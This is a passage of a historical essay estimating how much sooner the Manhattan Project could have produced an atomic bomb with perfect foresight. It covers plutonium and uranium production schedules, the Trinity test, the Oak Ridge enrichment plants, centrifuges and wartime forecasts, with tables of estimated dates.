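The last two weeks of the schedule had no slack, because Los Alamos could not shape the plutonium before it arrived. The finished plutonium parts left for the test site on 11 or 12 July, depending on the account, about 12 days after Los Alamos had received enough of the metal. Its metallurgists had developed their techniques only just before plutonium began to arrive in quantity. With foresight they would have known the right techniques from the start, but they would still have needed to practise on the small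 amounts from Oak Ridge. It seems reasonable to allow two weeks between the last delivery and a complete bomb.

### Polonium, aircraft and crews

The bomb also needed a neutron source, which used polonium, a scarce radioactive element. Charles Thomas, a research director at the chemical company Monsanto, began coordinating this work at the end of July 1943 and immediately set up a programme to get polonium from either existing residues or material irradiated in the project's reactors. Polonium loses half its radioactivity in about four and a half months, so the planner couldn't have stockpiled it far ahead. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge was running from November 1943 and could have supplied some before Hanford started, which is another reason not to skip it.

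The bomb casing was developed ahead of its contents. Parsons's group had two full bomb models by March 1944, one for the plutonium gun and one for an implosion bomb, and began testing them with B-29 bombers. Los Alamos didn't know exactly what would go inside the implosion bomb until nearly a year later.

Finding aircraft and crews to deliver a very early bomb would have been a problem. The B-29 first flew in combat in June 1944, and the Army Air Forces did not form the unit that dropped the atomic bombs until that December. A planner could have asked for modified aircraft and crews sooner, but would have been competing with everyone else who wanted the newest bomber. These constraints affect when the United States could have used a bomb, not when the bomb would have been ready.

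### What the Trinity test bought

The Trinity test used up one bomb's worth of plutonium to find out whether the bomb worked, and how well. Groves was reluctant at first, and agreed in 1944 on condition that the laboratory could recover the plutonium if the nuclear explosion failed (Seyl 2025, *Engineering against the clock*). Engineers therefore designed Jumbo, an enormous steel vessel, to contain the blast of the ordinary explosives. The project spent $12 million on it. In March 1945 Oppenheimer told the planners to assume they would not use it, since plutonium production was improving and people had more confidence in the design. Jumbo would also have ruined most of the measurements.

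Those measurements gave the project a lot of information that a planner with perfect foresight would already have had. As late as 10 July, the laboratory's best guess for the explosion was the equivalent of 4,000 tons of TNT. The first estimate from radiochemical analysis after the test was about 18,000 tons, and Carr cites a recent estimate of 24,800. Scientists also measured the blast to work out how high above a target the bomb should explode.

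The Trinity device was the first complete plutonium device, so skipping the test would not have produced one much sooner, but it would have freed the plutonium for a bomb that the Army could use. The Nagasaki bomb came 24 days after Trinity, so the gain in 1945 would have been about three weeks at most. The delay caused by using a bomb's worth of plutonium in a test was also shrinking quickly. Wellerstein (2015), in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings*, notes that the project expected at least one more bomb by the end of August and three or four in September, or one every eight to ten days.

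If the planner had run only B Reactor, a test would have delayed the first usable bomb longer, by more than a month. At the rates used in the previous section, producing the next 6.2 kilograms of plutonium would have taken about five weeks with two separation plants and seven with one.

The test also took people away from work on the bomb. About 250 men from Los Alamos were working at the site in the last days before the test, and some of them could have been making and inspecting parts instead. Groves had worried from the start that building a test site would distract the laboratory.

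The main argument for testing anyway is that even a design known to work can be built incorrectly. Los Alamos had plenty of trouble with workmanship in the last few days before the test. Many of the explosive castings had air gaps, and there were too few good ones, so Kistiakowsky spent most of a night drilling into faulty castings with a dental drill and filling the holes with molten explosive. Then the plutonium assembly would not slide into place because it had warmed up and expanded. In May, a stray electrical signal had set off a rehearsal with ordinary explosives a quarter of a second early, and some of the data was lost. With perfect foresight, the planner would have known that castings tended to have gaps, but somebody would still have had to inspect each one.

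Bainbridge pointed out that if the first implosion bomb failed over enemy territory, the United States would lose the advantage of surprise and might hand the enemy a large amount of recoverable plutonium.

On the other hand, Trinity showed only that the laboratory could build a working bomb. This was some evidence that the Nagasaki bomb was sound, but not proof, because the test destroyed the only device it checked. Project leaders were also willing to skip a full test when they were confident enough. They used the uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima after testing every component but never the whole weapon.

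Workmanship could also be checked without using any plutonium. On 14 July the physicist Edward Creutz fired a full-scale copy of the Trinity device with no plutonium in it. The first reading suggested that Trinity would fail, but the theorist Hans Bethe reanalyzed the data and concluded that it would probably work. A planner with perfect foresight would have known what a good result looked like. Firing two or three such copies would, however, have used up good castings, which were scarce.

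Skipping the test seems the better choice for a planner who is certain of the design. But Groves would have had to take the planner's word for it, and with enough plutonium for one bomb and no proof that the design worked, he might well have insisted on a test.

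## Enriched uranium and plants nobody built in 1942

The schedule so far is for a planner who builds what the Manhattan Project built, only sooner. A planner who knew everything might have built something different, in which case the construction time at Hanford would be a poor guide to how short the project could have been. Oak Ridge is a good place to look for better choices, because the Army designed its three enrichment plants there separately and fully linked them only in the last months of the war.

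### What went wrong at Oak Ridge

The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, used magnets to bend beams of uranium in a vacuum, so the lighter isotope curved more tightly and landed in its own collector. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, pumped a uranium gas through metal barriers full of tiny holes, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more often. The thermal diffusion plant, S-50, held a uranium compound between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter isotope drifted towards the hot side.

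| | Y-12 | K-25 | S-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 5 November 1942 | Late 1942 | 24 June 1944 |
| Ground broken | 18 February 1943 | June 1943 (power plant), September 1943 (main building) | 9 July 1944 |
| First useful output | February 1944 | March 1945 | October 1944, in small amounts |
| Main setback | Magnet coils shorted out | Nobody could make a good enough barrier | The project passed it over until 1944 |
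| Would foresight remove it? | Mostly | Partly | Yes, but the plant still needs steam |

Y-12 was the quickest to get going because Groves skipped nearly all the usual steps. He authorised it on the understanding that engineers would freeze the design of the first units immediately. Smyth's chapter on the plant, republished as the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, says the designs rested on "shrewd guesses rather than on adequate research". The project never built the pilot plant that its scientific committee had recommended. The research laboratory at Berkeley built a prototype, but it started running in April 1943, too late to affect the basic design.

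The plant built on these guesses did not work reliably. According to the Department of Energy, when the first group of units started up in the autumn of 1943, vacuum tanks leaked and moved out of line, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the magnet coils. Groves shut the group down on 15 December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second group did little better in January. The first four groups did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

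A planner with foresight would have kept the oil clean and recovered most of those four months. The planner would also have spared the Berkeley laboratory much of the work of designing 71 types of ion source and 115 types of receiver. But much of that work went on while the plant was being built and run, so cutting it would not have shortened the project.

Other delays at Y-12 had little to do with ignorance. According to the Department of Energy, shortages of electronic tubes, generators, regulators and other equipment were the most serious threat to Groves's deadline. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the magnets. The builders also needed blueprints faster than the draughtsmen could produce them, so complete drawings would have helped, as they would have at Hanford.

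K-25's problem was harder to solve. The Army approved the plant before anyone could make a suitable barrier, and there still wasn't one at the start of 1944. Popp and colleagues write that the difficulty of making barriers delayed the first gas until January 1945. Most of the building had been standing without barriers by then, since the construction workforce had peaked in April 1944.

With foresight, the planner would have known which barrier to make, but somebody would still have had to build a factory for it and improve its quality. Hanford's experience with slugs suggests that a known process could give poor results for months. The estimate below depends heavily on how much of the barrier delay was due to invention and how much to manufacturing.

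### A copy of a plant

Oak Ridge also provides the best evidence of how fast a large plant could be built from existing drawings. In the spring of 1945 the Army decided to build an addition to K-25, called K-27. The Manhattan District attributes the "extraordinary speed" of the work to the insistence that K-27 be virtually a copy of part of K-25.

Crews broke ground for K-27, a copy of K-25, on 3 April 1945. They ran the first units 178 days later and began processing uranium on 16 December, 257 days after breaking ground. K-25 had taken about 547 days from the start of its main building to its first production, so K-27 took slightly less than half as long.

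The comparison overstates how much time blueprints alone would have saved. K-27 was smaller than K-25, and its builders already had a trained workforce, a town and suppliers who had spent two years learning to make the parts. A planner in 1942 could have had the drawings but none of these. It seems fair to treat 257 days as a lower limit for a plant of this kind, not as a target.

### Why thermal diffusion came last

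Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had a small thermal diffusion plant running in Washington by November 1942. Groves had visited his laboratory in September, two days before taking charge of the Manhattan Project, and left thinking the work lacked urgency.

OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* gives two further reasons for the neglect. Roosevelt had told the scientists to keep the Navy out of the bomb project, and the project's scientific leaders thought the process would take too long to contribute much. They were right about the plant they had in mind, which would take uranium all the way to bomb quality. Reviewers calculated in January 1943 that it would need 18 months to build and then 600 days to reach equilibrium, and so would produce nothing before 1946. One reviewer suggested using thermal diffusion only for the first part of the enrichment, but the committee turned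 him down.

Oppenheimer revived the idea in April 1944. He pointed out that slightly enriched uranium from the Navy's process could feed Y-12 and raise its output. Smyth explains that doubling the concentration of uranium-235 in the feed would yield about twice as much product and make it purer.

Once Groves accepted the idea, the plant went up quickly. He approved it on 24 June and collected the Navy's blueprints two days later. It consisted of 21 copies of the Navy's latest pilot plant, and the first copy was running by 16 September, 69 days after ground-breaking. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant*, the historian Ray Smith tells a story in which Groves asked for the plant in 90 days and, when the contractor said this was impossible, cut the time to 80. The whole plant met neither deadline. Leaks delayed it through the autumn, and it was not fully working until March 1945.

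(The Department of Energy's histories start the 90 days on 27 September. That can't be right, because part of the plant was already running by then. It is probably a slip for 27 June.)

The plant started too late to contribute much. Abelson recalls testimony to Congress that the plant shortened the war by seven days. Groves later wrote that he would have gone ahead much sooner and built it bigger if he had appreciated the possibilities.

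### Running the plants in series

By the spring of 1945 all three plants were working on the same uranium. S-50 enriched it slightly, K-25 enriched it further and Y-12 finished it. The record suggests this was mostly a decision rather than a discovery, although Ord says the project realised very late in the war that each process worked best at a different level of enrichment. The reviewer's suggestion about thermal diffusion dates from January 1943, and late that summer the Army cut K-25 back and assigned it to feed Y-12.

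The Manhattan District offers a better explanation for the delay. Early on, each process had to be able to work without the others, because nobody could tell which of them would succeed, if any. As late as 16 January 1945, the Army told engineers to start designing the extra sections that would let K-25 make nearly bomb-quality uranium by itself. It cancelled that work on 16 March, when it formally decided to combine K-25 with Y-12. In practice, the combination had begun earlier. The Atomic Archive describes Nichols managing a complicated feed schedule for all three plants that winter.

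Perfect foresight would make this hedge unnecessary. A planner who knew that all three processes would work could have designed each one from the start for its own part of the enrichment.

### When could the uranium have been ready?

Popp and colleagues estimate that Oak Ridge had made about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb, by the middle of August 1945, and another 165 kilograms by the end of the year. The later production averaged about 1.2 kilograms a day, or enough for a bomb every 58 days.

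Ordering the thermal diffusion plant in 1942, with no other change, would have brought the uranium bomb forward by roughly two to six weeks, some of which the real plant had already gained. Oppenheimer thought the plant's product could raise Y-12's output by 30 to 40 per cent, but the experts whom Groves sent to check his figures found them optimistic. Even if the gain had been 35 per cent over the whole of Y-12's production, Oak Ridge would have had its 70 kilograms on the day when it actually had 52. The remaining 18 kilograms would have taken 15 days to produce at the late-1945 rate, or 45 days at a third of that rate.

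An earlier thermal diffusion plant would have needed its own boilers. S-50 took its steam from K-25's power plant, which was almost complete when Groves ordered S-50 in June 1944. In 1945 the project built a separate boiler house for S-50 in about five months, using boilers the Navy had bought for escort ships and no longer needed. In early 1943 the Navy presumably still needed them for the ships.

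The larger gain comes from having K-25 early. Oak Ridge made most of its late-1945 uranium after S-50 closed in September, so a working K-25 mattered far more to the combined system than S-50 did.

The table gives two estimates for all three plants running in series from the beginning. The faster estimate starts K-25 and its power plant on the same day as Y-12 and allows a year before K-25 produces anything, about as long as the power plant took to build, assuming the barrier is ready by then. The slower estimate starts the main building in June 1943, when work on the power plant actually began, and allows the historical 547 days, which treats the barrier as mainly a manufacturing problem. Both assume that Oak Ridge averages half its late-1945 rate while the plants get going, so 70 kilograms takes 117 days.

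| | Quick assumptions | Slow assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Work on K-25 starts | 18 February 1943 (Day 148) | 1 June 1943 (Day 251) |
| K-25 starts producing | 18 February 1944 (Day 513) | 29 November 1944 (Day 798) |
| Enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb | 14 June 1944 (Day 630) | 26 March 1945 (Day 915) |

That is between four and fourteen months before Hiroshima. The thermal diffusion plant isn't in the table because its schedule would have had slack in both cases. Even at the historical pace, crews could have built it in eight months while others worked on K-25.

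The quick date is hard to believe because K-25 and Y-12 each needed about 20,000 construction workers at their peaks. On this schedule both peaks would have fallen in 1943, before the town or the suppliers were ready. The planner could close Hanford and send everyone to Tennessee, but Y-12's builders were already short of skilled people, and the shortage of generators and electronic tubes would have been worse a year earlier.

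Electricity was probably less of an obstacle than it looks. Popp and colleagues put Oak Ridge's share of US power production at close to 1 per cent by the end of the war. That is much more plausible than the Department of Energy's figure of one-seventh, because Popp and colleagues also report that Y-12 used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours over nearly two years, when the country was producing about 270 billion a year.

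Under the quick assumptions, the uranium is ready within a week of the plutonium, which could have been separated by about Day 636. Under the slow assumptions, the plutonium is ready on Day 783 and the uranium more than four months later. Uranium's one real advantage is that the gun bomb was simple enough to use without a full test. If everything at Oak Ridge had gone perfectly, the uranium bomb might have been ready a couple of weeks before the plutonium bomb. That gain doesn't justify choosing a route that cost three times as much, so the main estimate is still based on plutonium.

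### The centrifuge

The free-choice planner can ignore all three of these plants and use gas centrifuges, which do most enrichment today. A centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. Centrifuges need far less power than gaseous diffusion, so the planner would not have to start by building an enormous power station.

The centrifuge was a familiar idea in 1942. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, writes that the American programme strongly favoured centrifuges early on, and that in 1941 it gave them nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. One physicist, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, was in charge of all the work. His machines never became reliable enough, and the project gave up on them around the end of 1943. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, describes the abandoned technology as still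 immature.

In Germany, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth began running uranium through small centrifuges in 1942 and enriched it slightly. Bombing forced them to move the work repeatedly, and Germany never built a centrifuge plant.

Captured scientists in the Soviet Union, among them the German Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe, developed the centrifuge that eventually worked. By the early 1950s they had changed how the rotor was supported and driven, and these fairly simple changes fixed most of the mechanical problems that had defeated Beams. In a later article that Wellerstein discusses, Kemp points out that all the engineering solutions they used predated the Manhattan Project. He concludes that the American programme was "frustrated not by the limitations of manufacturing or the technology of the day" but by a preliminary design that nobody developed fully. Ord agrees, and thinks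 the American and Soviet teams settled on a basic design too early and then only tinkered with it.

If Kemp is right, this is the clearest case of foresight changing what the project could build. The United States pursued every enrichment method it could think of, but as Wellerstein notes, it usually gave each method to a single laboratory, so one mistake in Virginia was enough to lose the centrifuge. A planner with perfect foresight would have given Beams the right drawings in September 1942.

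However, the fact that a good centrifuge could have been made in 1942 doesn't show that a plant could have been built. A centrifuge plant needs thousands of machines that run for months without breaking. Kemp's argument is about whether the design was possible with the engineering of the time, not how long American factories would have taken to mass-produce it.

Postwar history isn't much help here. The Soviet Union did not start its first pilot plant until 1957, several years after it had a working centrifuge, but it already had gaseous diffusion plants and wasn't racing to finish its first bomb. Later centrifuges used stronger steels and then carbon fibre, which the factories of 1942 could not have supplied. Ord's estimate that centrifuges are about 50 times as efficient as the other methods probably describes these later machines. The early ones didn't need special materials, so materials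 did not rule out a 1942 plant, but it would have needed many more machines than a modern plant to do the same work.

The closest wartime comparison is S-50. Its 2,142 columns were long metal tubes that had to be made to very fine tolerances. The contractor approached 23 companies, and two took the work. They received their first orders on 5 July 1944, and all the columns were in place in January 1945.

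S-50's columns had no moving parts, whereas a centrifuge rotor spins so fast that a small flaw can wreck it. Even with perfect drawings, thousands of centrifuges would probably have taken at least as long to build as the columns. Factories would also have needed to tool up first, when aircraft builders wanted the same precision machine shops.

If tooling up and learning to make the machines takes six months, and making and installing them takes another six, a plant that matches Oak Ridge's late-1945 output would then need 58 days to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The uranium would be ready by about Day 423, seven months ahead of the quickest plutonium schedule. If each stage takes a year instead, the date is about Day 789, slightly later than the slow plutonium schedule.

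The whole case for the centrifuge depends on whether industry could have learned to mass-produce it in months or in years. Years seems closer to the truth. Alcoa had known how to weld aluminium cans for years and still found that half of its supposedly tight slugs leaked, and a slug, unlike a centrifuge, doesn't have to spin. But nobody tried to mass-produce centrifuges in wartime with finished drawings, and a good production engineer might reasonably argue for an estimate in between.

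The centrifuge remains the most serious threat to the claim that construction at Hanford set the limit, though only in the free-choice case.

### Bombs that need less material

The planner could also save time by changing the bomb instead of the factories. A design that needed less plutonium would shorten the wait for it. Popp and colleagues write that by the time of Hiroshima, Los Alamos scientists were already considering a more efficient weapon that would use both uranium and plutonium, but Groves wanted to stick to proven designs until the war was over.

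The table uses the earlier production rates to show how many days the planner would save for various percentage reductions from 6.2 kilograms. The percentages are illustrative and don't correspond to particular designs. The last column uses the earlier schedule for the first bomb, in which a single separation plant processes a ton of slugs a day.

| Reduction in plutonium per bomb | One reactor at full power | Three reactors at full power | First bomb, one separation plant |
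|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 days | 1 day | 6 days |
| 25 per cent | 8 days | 3 days | 17 days |
| 50 per cent | 17 days | 6 days | 36 days |

The reactors make plutonium so quickly that even halving the amount saves less than three weeks. The saving is larger for the first bomb because the separation plant is the bottleneck. With two separation plants, halving the amount would save about 24 days instead of 36.

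Once Hanford was running steadily, a design that used less plutonium would have helped mainly to produce more bombs, rather than to produce the first one sooner. Halving the plutonium in each bomb would have doubled the number available.

Halving the material in the uranium bomb would save 29 days at the late-1945 production rate. Implosion could have used far less uranium than the gun design, but the planner would then have to wait for Los Alamos to make implosion work, and the uranium route would lose its main attraction, simplicity.

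Knowing how much enriched uranium a bomb needed would have helped even without a better design. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had suggested. Groves then doubled the size of Y-12 while its first buildings were still going up, and the manufacturers had to queue the new orders behind the old ones. A planner with foresight would have ordered the right number of machines the first time.

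## The shortest schedule, added up

A planner given every answer on 23 September 1942, along with complete drawings of the plants the project eventually built, could probably have had a plutonium bomb ready around the end of October 1944, eight or nine months before the Trinity test. The plausible range is July 1944 to February 1945. These dates come from adding up the durations estimated in the earlier sections and are only as reliable as those estimates. No historical document gives them.

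### The durations

The table gives low, central and high values in days for each step on the way to a plutonium bomb.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with DuPont, and land | 58 | 74 | 89 | An approach in the first week, or the actual signing date |
| Camp, roads and power | 81 | 140 | 162 | Hanford in 1943 |
| Reactor drawings (answers-only case), counted from the contract | 109 | 162 | 245 | The Oak Ridge pilot reactor, or Hanford |
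| Reactor building, up to first fuel | 339 | 339 | 339 | B Reactor |
| Water plant, built alongside | 339 or less | 339 or less | 383 | B Reactor |
| Loading and start-up | 13 | 13 | 13 | B Reactor |
| Rise to full power | 11 | 18 | 25 | F Reactor, or B Reactor once fully loaded |
| First irradiation | 33 | 33 | 33 | Rate of plutonium production |
| Cooling | 28 | 28 | 35 | First batches at Hanford |
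| Separating 6.2 kilograms | 73 | 108 | 108 | Two separation plants, or one |
| Shaping the plutonium and final assembly | 14 | 14 | 17 | Los Alamos in July 1945 |

Most of the central values are either the historical figure or a midpoint, but the camp's is closer to the slow end of its range because Hanford was short of workers from the beginning. B Reactor took 38 days to reach full power, but the table counts this as 25 because the reactor was already making plutonium on the way up. Foresight might also have shortened the reactor's construction by a few weeks, which would make every date below earlier by up to the same amount.

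Three other jobs go on at the same time. A full load of fuel is ready on Day 400, 478 or 556 in the low, central and high cases. The bomb, apart from its plutonium, is ready on Day 554, 572 or 710. The separation plant takes 360 days to build, and its start date depends on when workers are available.

A step can't start until the last thing it needs is ready, and this matters at three points. The reactor can't be loaded until the building, the water plant and the fuel are ready. Separation can't start until the slugs have cooled and the separation plant is finished. The bomb can't be assembled until its plutonium parts and all its other components are ready.

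For the central blueprint case, the dates work out as follows:

- 74 + 140 = Day 214, when work on the reactor starts
- 214 + 339 = Day 553, when the reactor is ready for fuel (the fuel has been ready since Day 478)
- 553 + 13 + 18 + 33 + 28 = Day 645, when the first slugs have cooled
- 645 + 108 = Day 753, when there is enough separated plutonium
- 753 + 14 = Day 767, when the bomb is complete (the rest of it has been ready since Day 572)

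Day 767 is 29 October 1944, which is 260 days before Trinity. The same sum gives Day 650 with the low values and Day 865 with the high ones.

The low total requires every step to go as well as it plausibly could. Most of these steps draw on the same welders, pipefitters and carpenters, so a labour shortage would slow the camp, the reactor and the separation plant together. Good luck on one step is therefore less likely to offset bad luck on another than in many projects, and the slow end of the range deserves more weight than the fast end.

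### Results for the three kinds of planner

The answers-only planner has to wait for reactor drawings as well as the site. In the central case, the drawings arrive on Day 236, which is 22 days after the site is ready, and the bomb is finished 22 days later than with blueprints. In the high case, the drawings arrive 83 days after the site is ready, but the bomb is only 39 days later than with blueprints, because crews can start the slow water plant without the reactor drawings, as they did in 1943.

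The separation plant needs drawings too. In 1943 about seven months passed between the choice of a chemical process and serious construction. If the drawings took all of that time, they would be ready on Day 288 in the central case, just before they were needed. The low case assumes the draughtsmen were faster. Knowing the process in advance might have helped them less than it seems. Smyth explains that the engineers based the plant's basic design on one process and then switched to another without trouble, because the work consisted of repeated cycles that could use the same equipment.

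The free-choice planner can build gas centrifuges or Hanford, whichever is quicker. The table shows the date for each case, with the months saved relative to 16 July 1945 in brackets.

| Case | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers-only, from September 1942 | 1 August 1944 (11) | 20 November 1944 (8) | 15 March 1945 (4) |
| Blueprint, from September 1942 | 4 July 1944 (12) | 29 October 1944 (9) | 4 February 1945 (5) |
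| Free-choice, from September 1942 | 30 March 1944 (16) | 29 October 1944 (9) | 4 February 1945 (5) |
| Answers-only, from January 1942 | 19 December 1943 (19) | 17 April 1944 (15) | 21 July 1944 (12) |
| Blueprint, from January 1942 | 19 December 1943 (19) | 17 April 1944 (15) | 21 July 1944 (12) |
| Free-choice, from January 1942 | 9 July 1943 (24) | 14 March 1944 (16) | 21 July 1944 (12) |

Counting from September, centrifuges help only if factories can learn to mass-produce them within about a year. The enriched uranium would then be ready by Day 423, and Los Alamos would become the bottleneck. The earliest date assumes that the laboratory needs a full year from its opening, though a uranium gun might take less. If tooling up and production take two years, the centrifuge bomb is ready on Day 803, five weeks after the plutonium bomb, so the planner builds Hanford.

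The answers-only and blueprint rows are identical on the January clock because both reactors would have had to wait for uranium fuel, and better reactor drawings wouldn't have shortened that wait. A planner starting in January would have had to get the refining and metal-making going first. The St. Louis refinery agreed to its work in early May, so starting in January would have gained about four months on the fuel, compared with almost nine months on everything else. In the central blueprint case, the reactor would have been ready on 8 July 1943 and its full load of fuel on 16 September.

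So starting 265 days sooner brings the central blueprint date forward by only 195 days. The uranium shortage would affect a centrifuge plant less, since Ord estimates that each uranium bomb needed only about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and so the free-choice planner does slightly better from January. But July 1943 is hard to believe, because Los Alamos would have had to open in July 1942, and factories that had never made a centrifuge would have had to make thousands within a few months.

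### Removing the delays one at a time

Los Alamos had enough plutonium by Day 1,010 and tested the bomb on Day 1,027. The two longest chains of work therefore finished almost together, and speeding up only one would have saved very little time.

The next table starts from what actually happened and removes one delay after another until it reaches the central blueprint schedule.

| Delay removed | Bomb complete | Days gained | What now sets the date |
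|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 1,027 | 0 | Plutonium and bomb design |
| Search for a bomb design | Day 1,024 | 3 | Plutonium |
| Troubles in start-up and separation | Day 938 | 86 | T Plant, by 12 days |
| Late start on the reactor | Day 910 | 28 | T Plant |
| Late start on T Plant | Day 861 | 49 | Fuel |
| Troubles with fuel | Day 767 | 94 | Reactor |

Solving the bomb design saves only three days by itself, because the plutonium still arrives at the end of June 1945. But unless the design is solved, the later savings would not shorten the schedule, because Los Alamos would still have been working on the bomb in July.

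Starting the reactor early also disappoints. The building would be ready on Day 553, but DuPont couldn't have supplied a load of fuel before about Day 647. Even then, the slugs would have to wait for T Plant to open on Day 825. The wait isn't entirely wasted, because the slugs can gain more plutonium in the reactor meanwhile. (The calculation doesn't let any slug stay longer than 133 days, the longest stay in the basic schedule.)

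The number of days each fix saves also depends on the order. If the planner fixes the fuel before T Plant, the fuel fix saves one day instead of 94, because T Plant still isn't ready to take the slugs. Fixing T Plant afterwards saves 142 days instead of 49. The total is 143 days in either order, but because the split changes, it makes little sense to ask how many days of delay the fuel problem caused on its own.

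Adding up the time saved on each job greatly overstates how much sooner the bomb would be ready. In the central schedule, the reactor is ready 168 days earlier than it was in history, the fuel 169, T Plant 180 and the bomb design 455. Those savings total 972 days, nearly the length of the entire project, but the bomb is ready only 260 days earlier.

### Not enough workers to build everything at once

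The central schedule assumes that crews can start T Plant soon after they start the reactor. The first cooled slugs are ready on Day 645 and T Plant takes 360 days to build, so its crews have to start by Day 285, which is 71 days after the reactor crews start.

In 1943 DuPont gave up trying to build B Reactor and T Plant at the same time, and serious work on T Plant began about 83 days after the first stakes were driven for B Reactor. The table shows how the central date changes if the gap is longer than 71 days.

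| Gap between starting the reactor and T Plant | T Plant opens late by | Bomb delayed by | Bomb complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 days | 0 days | 0 days | Day 767 |
| 83 days, as in 1943–44 | 12 days | 3 days | Day 770 |
| 120 days | 49 days | 21 days | Day 788 |
| 180 days | 109 days | 71 days | Day 838 |
| 339 days, after the reactor is finished | 268 days | 230 days | Day 997 |

A short delay to T Plant does little harm, because richer slugs make up for most of it. Beyond about four months, each further day lost at T Plant delays the bomb by nearly a day. If the same crews had to finish the reactor before starting T Plant, the bomb would be ready only a month before Trinity, and almost all the time gained through foresight would be lost.

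This is the weakest point in the estimate. The historical gap was close to 71 days, which is encouraging, but DuPont's workforce was much larger by January 1944 than it could have been in the summer of 1943. However, DuPont was building two more reactors and two more separation plants, which the planner could have postponed.

Building a second separation plant might even delay the bomb. With enough workers, it would save 35 days. But if the extra work delayed the start of both plants until 180 days after the reactor, the bomb would be ready on Day 808, about six weeks later than with one plant built promptly.

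The central date also depends heavily on the camp. It would move to Day 708 if crews could start on the reactor 81 days after arriving, and to Day 789 if they needed 162 days. With the 81-day start, the fuel would be ready only 16 days before the reactor, so starting even sooner would save little more time.

The third large uncertainty is the temperature of the river. In the central case, the reactor starts up on 11 April 1944 and has to run through the summer without the refrigeration that DuPont left out of B Reactor. If warm water limited it to half power, for example, each ton of uranium would gain plutonium half as fast, and T Plant would need 152 days instead of 100 to separate enough for a bomb. That would add more than seven weeks, though the true delay would be shorter because the river is warm for only part of the time. The planner could avoid the delay by building the refrigeration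 plant, but that would take some of the scarce pipefitters.

In the central case, bomb design could take until Day 710 and still finish with time to spare. In the low case, finishing that late would delay the result by 60 days.

### What people expected in 1942

When the physicist Arthur Compton took charge of the plutonium work around the turn of 1942, he proposed a timetable with a chain reaction by January 1943 and a usable bomb by January 1945. Fermi's reactor achieved the chain reaction about a month early, but the Trinity test came about six months after the target date for the bomb.

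A meeting at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 produced a tentative construction programme. Groves later wrote that its target dates were wholly unrealistic because researchers didn't yet know enough to start on even general design criteria. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, uses this example to show how little anyone could plan at the start.

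A more careful forecast came in December. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, chaired the Military Policy Committee. On 15 December 1942 he sent the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff the committee's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942). It gave these chances of starting production at one bomb a month:

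| Start of production | Chance |
|---|---|
| Before 1 June 1944 | Extremely small |
| Before 1 January 1945 | Somewhat better |
| Before or during the first half of 1945 | Good |

The forecast assumed that construction would start immediately with the highest priorities. The summary at the front gave a slightly more optimistic best estimate of around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945.

The forecast was very good for one made less than two weeks after the first chain reaction. If we count the Trinity test, the project missed the first half of 1945 by 16 days. Starting production by June 1944, the earliest date in the forecast, would have required nearly everything to go right, which is more or less what foresight provides. The low blueprint estimate is 4 July 1944, only a month later.

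This agreement is some evidence, though not strong, that the estimate is about right. Bush was forecasting steady production, which is harder than making one bomb. He was also forecasting for the wrong plants, since his reviewers had recommended helium-cooled reactors, and the agreement could be the result of two errors cancelling out.

Compton's date of January 1945 is close to the central estimates of October and November 1944, but his schedule started earlier, in January 1942, and allowed three years. With perfect foresight from that same month, the central estimate is April 1944, so the project would still have taken about two years and three months.

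The cost forecasts were much worse. Bush expected the programme to cost about $400 million, but the government spent about $1.8 billion in the three years after committing to it. The plan included $10 million for a small electromagnetic plant, which would probably be enlarged during construction, and $150 million for a diffusion plant. Ord puts the electromagnetic method at 25 per cent of the budget and gaseous diffusion at 27 per cent, so each cost well over $400 million.

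The forecast was off by six months on the date and by more than a factor of four on the cost, which suggests that when something went wrong, Groves usually spent more money to protect the schedule. Perfect foresight would have saved much of that money.

### Why foresight saves more money than time

Groves had two expensive ways of avoiding delay. The first was to build before the research was finished. He wrote that the project could never wait for proof of one step before starting the next.

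Suppose DuPont had waited for the Oak Ridge pilot reactor to start on 4 November 1943 before designing the Hanford reactors. If the design had still taken 245 days, the drawings would have been ready on Day 652 instead of Day 376. If every later step had slipped by the same amount, the Trinity test would have taken place in April 1946. The gamble of starting the design early therefore saved roughly nine months, and perfect foresight would have saved about nine more.

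His other way of avoiding delay was to pursue several routes at once. In May 1942 James Conant warned Bush against dropping any of the five methods then being developed for making bomb material. They looked equally promising, but he thought unforeseen delays could make one six months or a year slower than another. Anyone who dropped two or three might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

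This could easily have happened. The reviewers who reported to Bush that autumn thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success. They said reactors might give the earliest result, but with many uncertainties, and they didn't consider the electromagnetic method practical at its existing capacity. If Groves had backed only gaseous diffusion, he would have relied on a plant that produced nothing useful until March 1945.

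Plutonium was a gamble for a more basic reason: nobody could be sure it would explode. Bush expected that finding out would take about half a kilogram of plutonium, which he hoped to have early in 1944. Hanford had to be half built by then, or it would be finished too late to matter.

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, used the bomb project as an example of when to develop rival solutions side by side. As Lenfle recounts, they recommended this when nobody knew enough to choose one solution and there was no time to try them in turn. They found that the benefit fell off quickly beyond three or four attempts. The project stayed near that limit, with three main production routes from late 1942 and thermal diffusion added in 1944.

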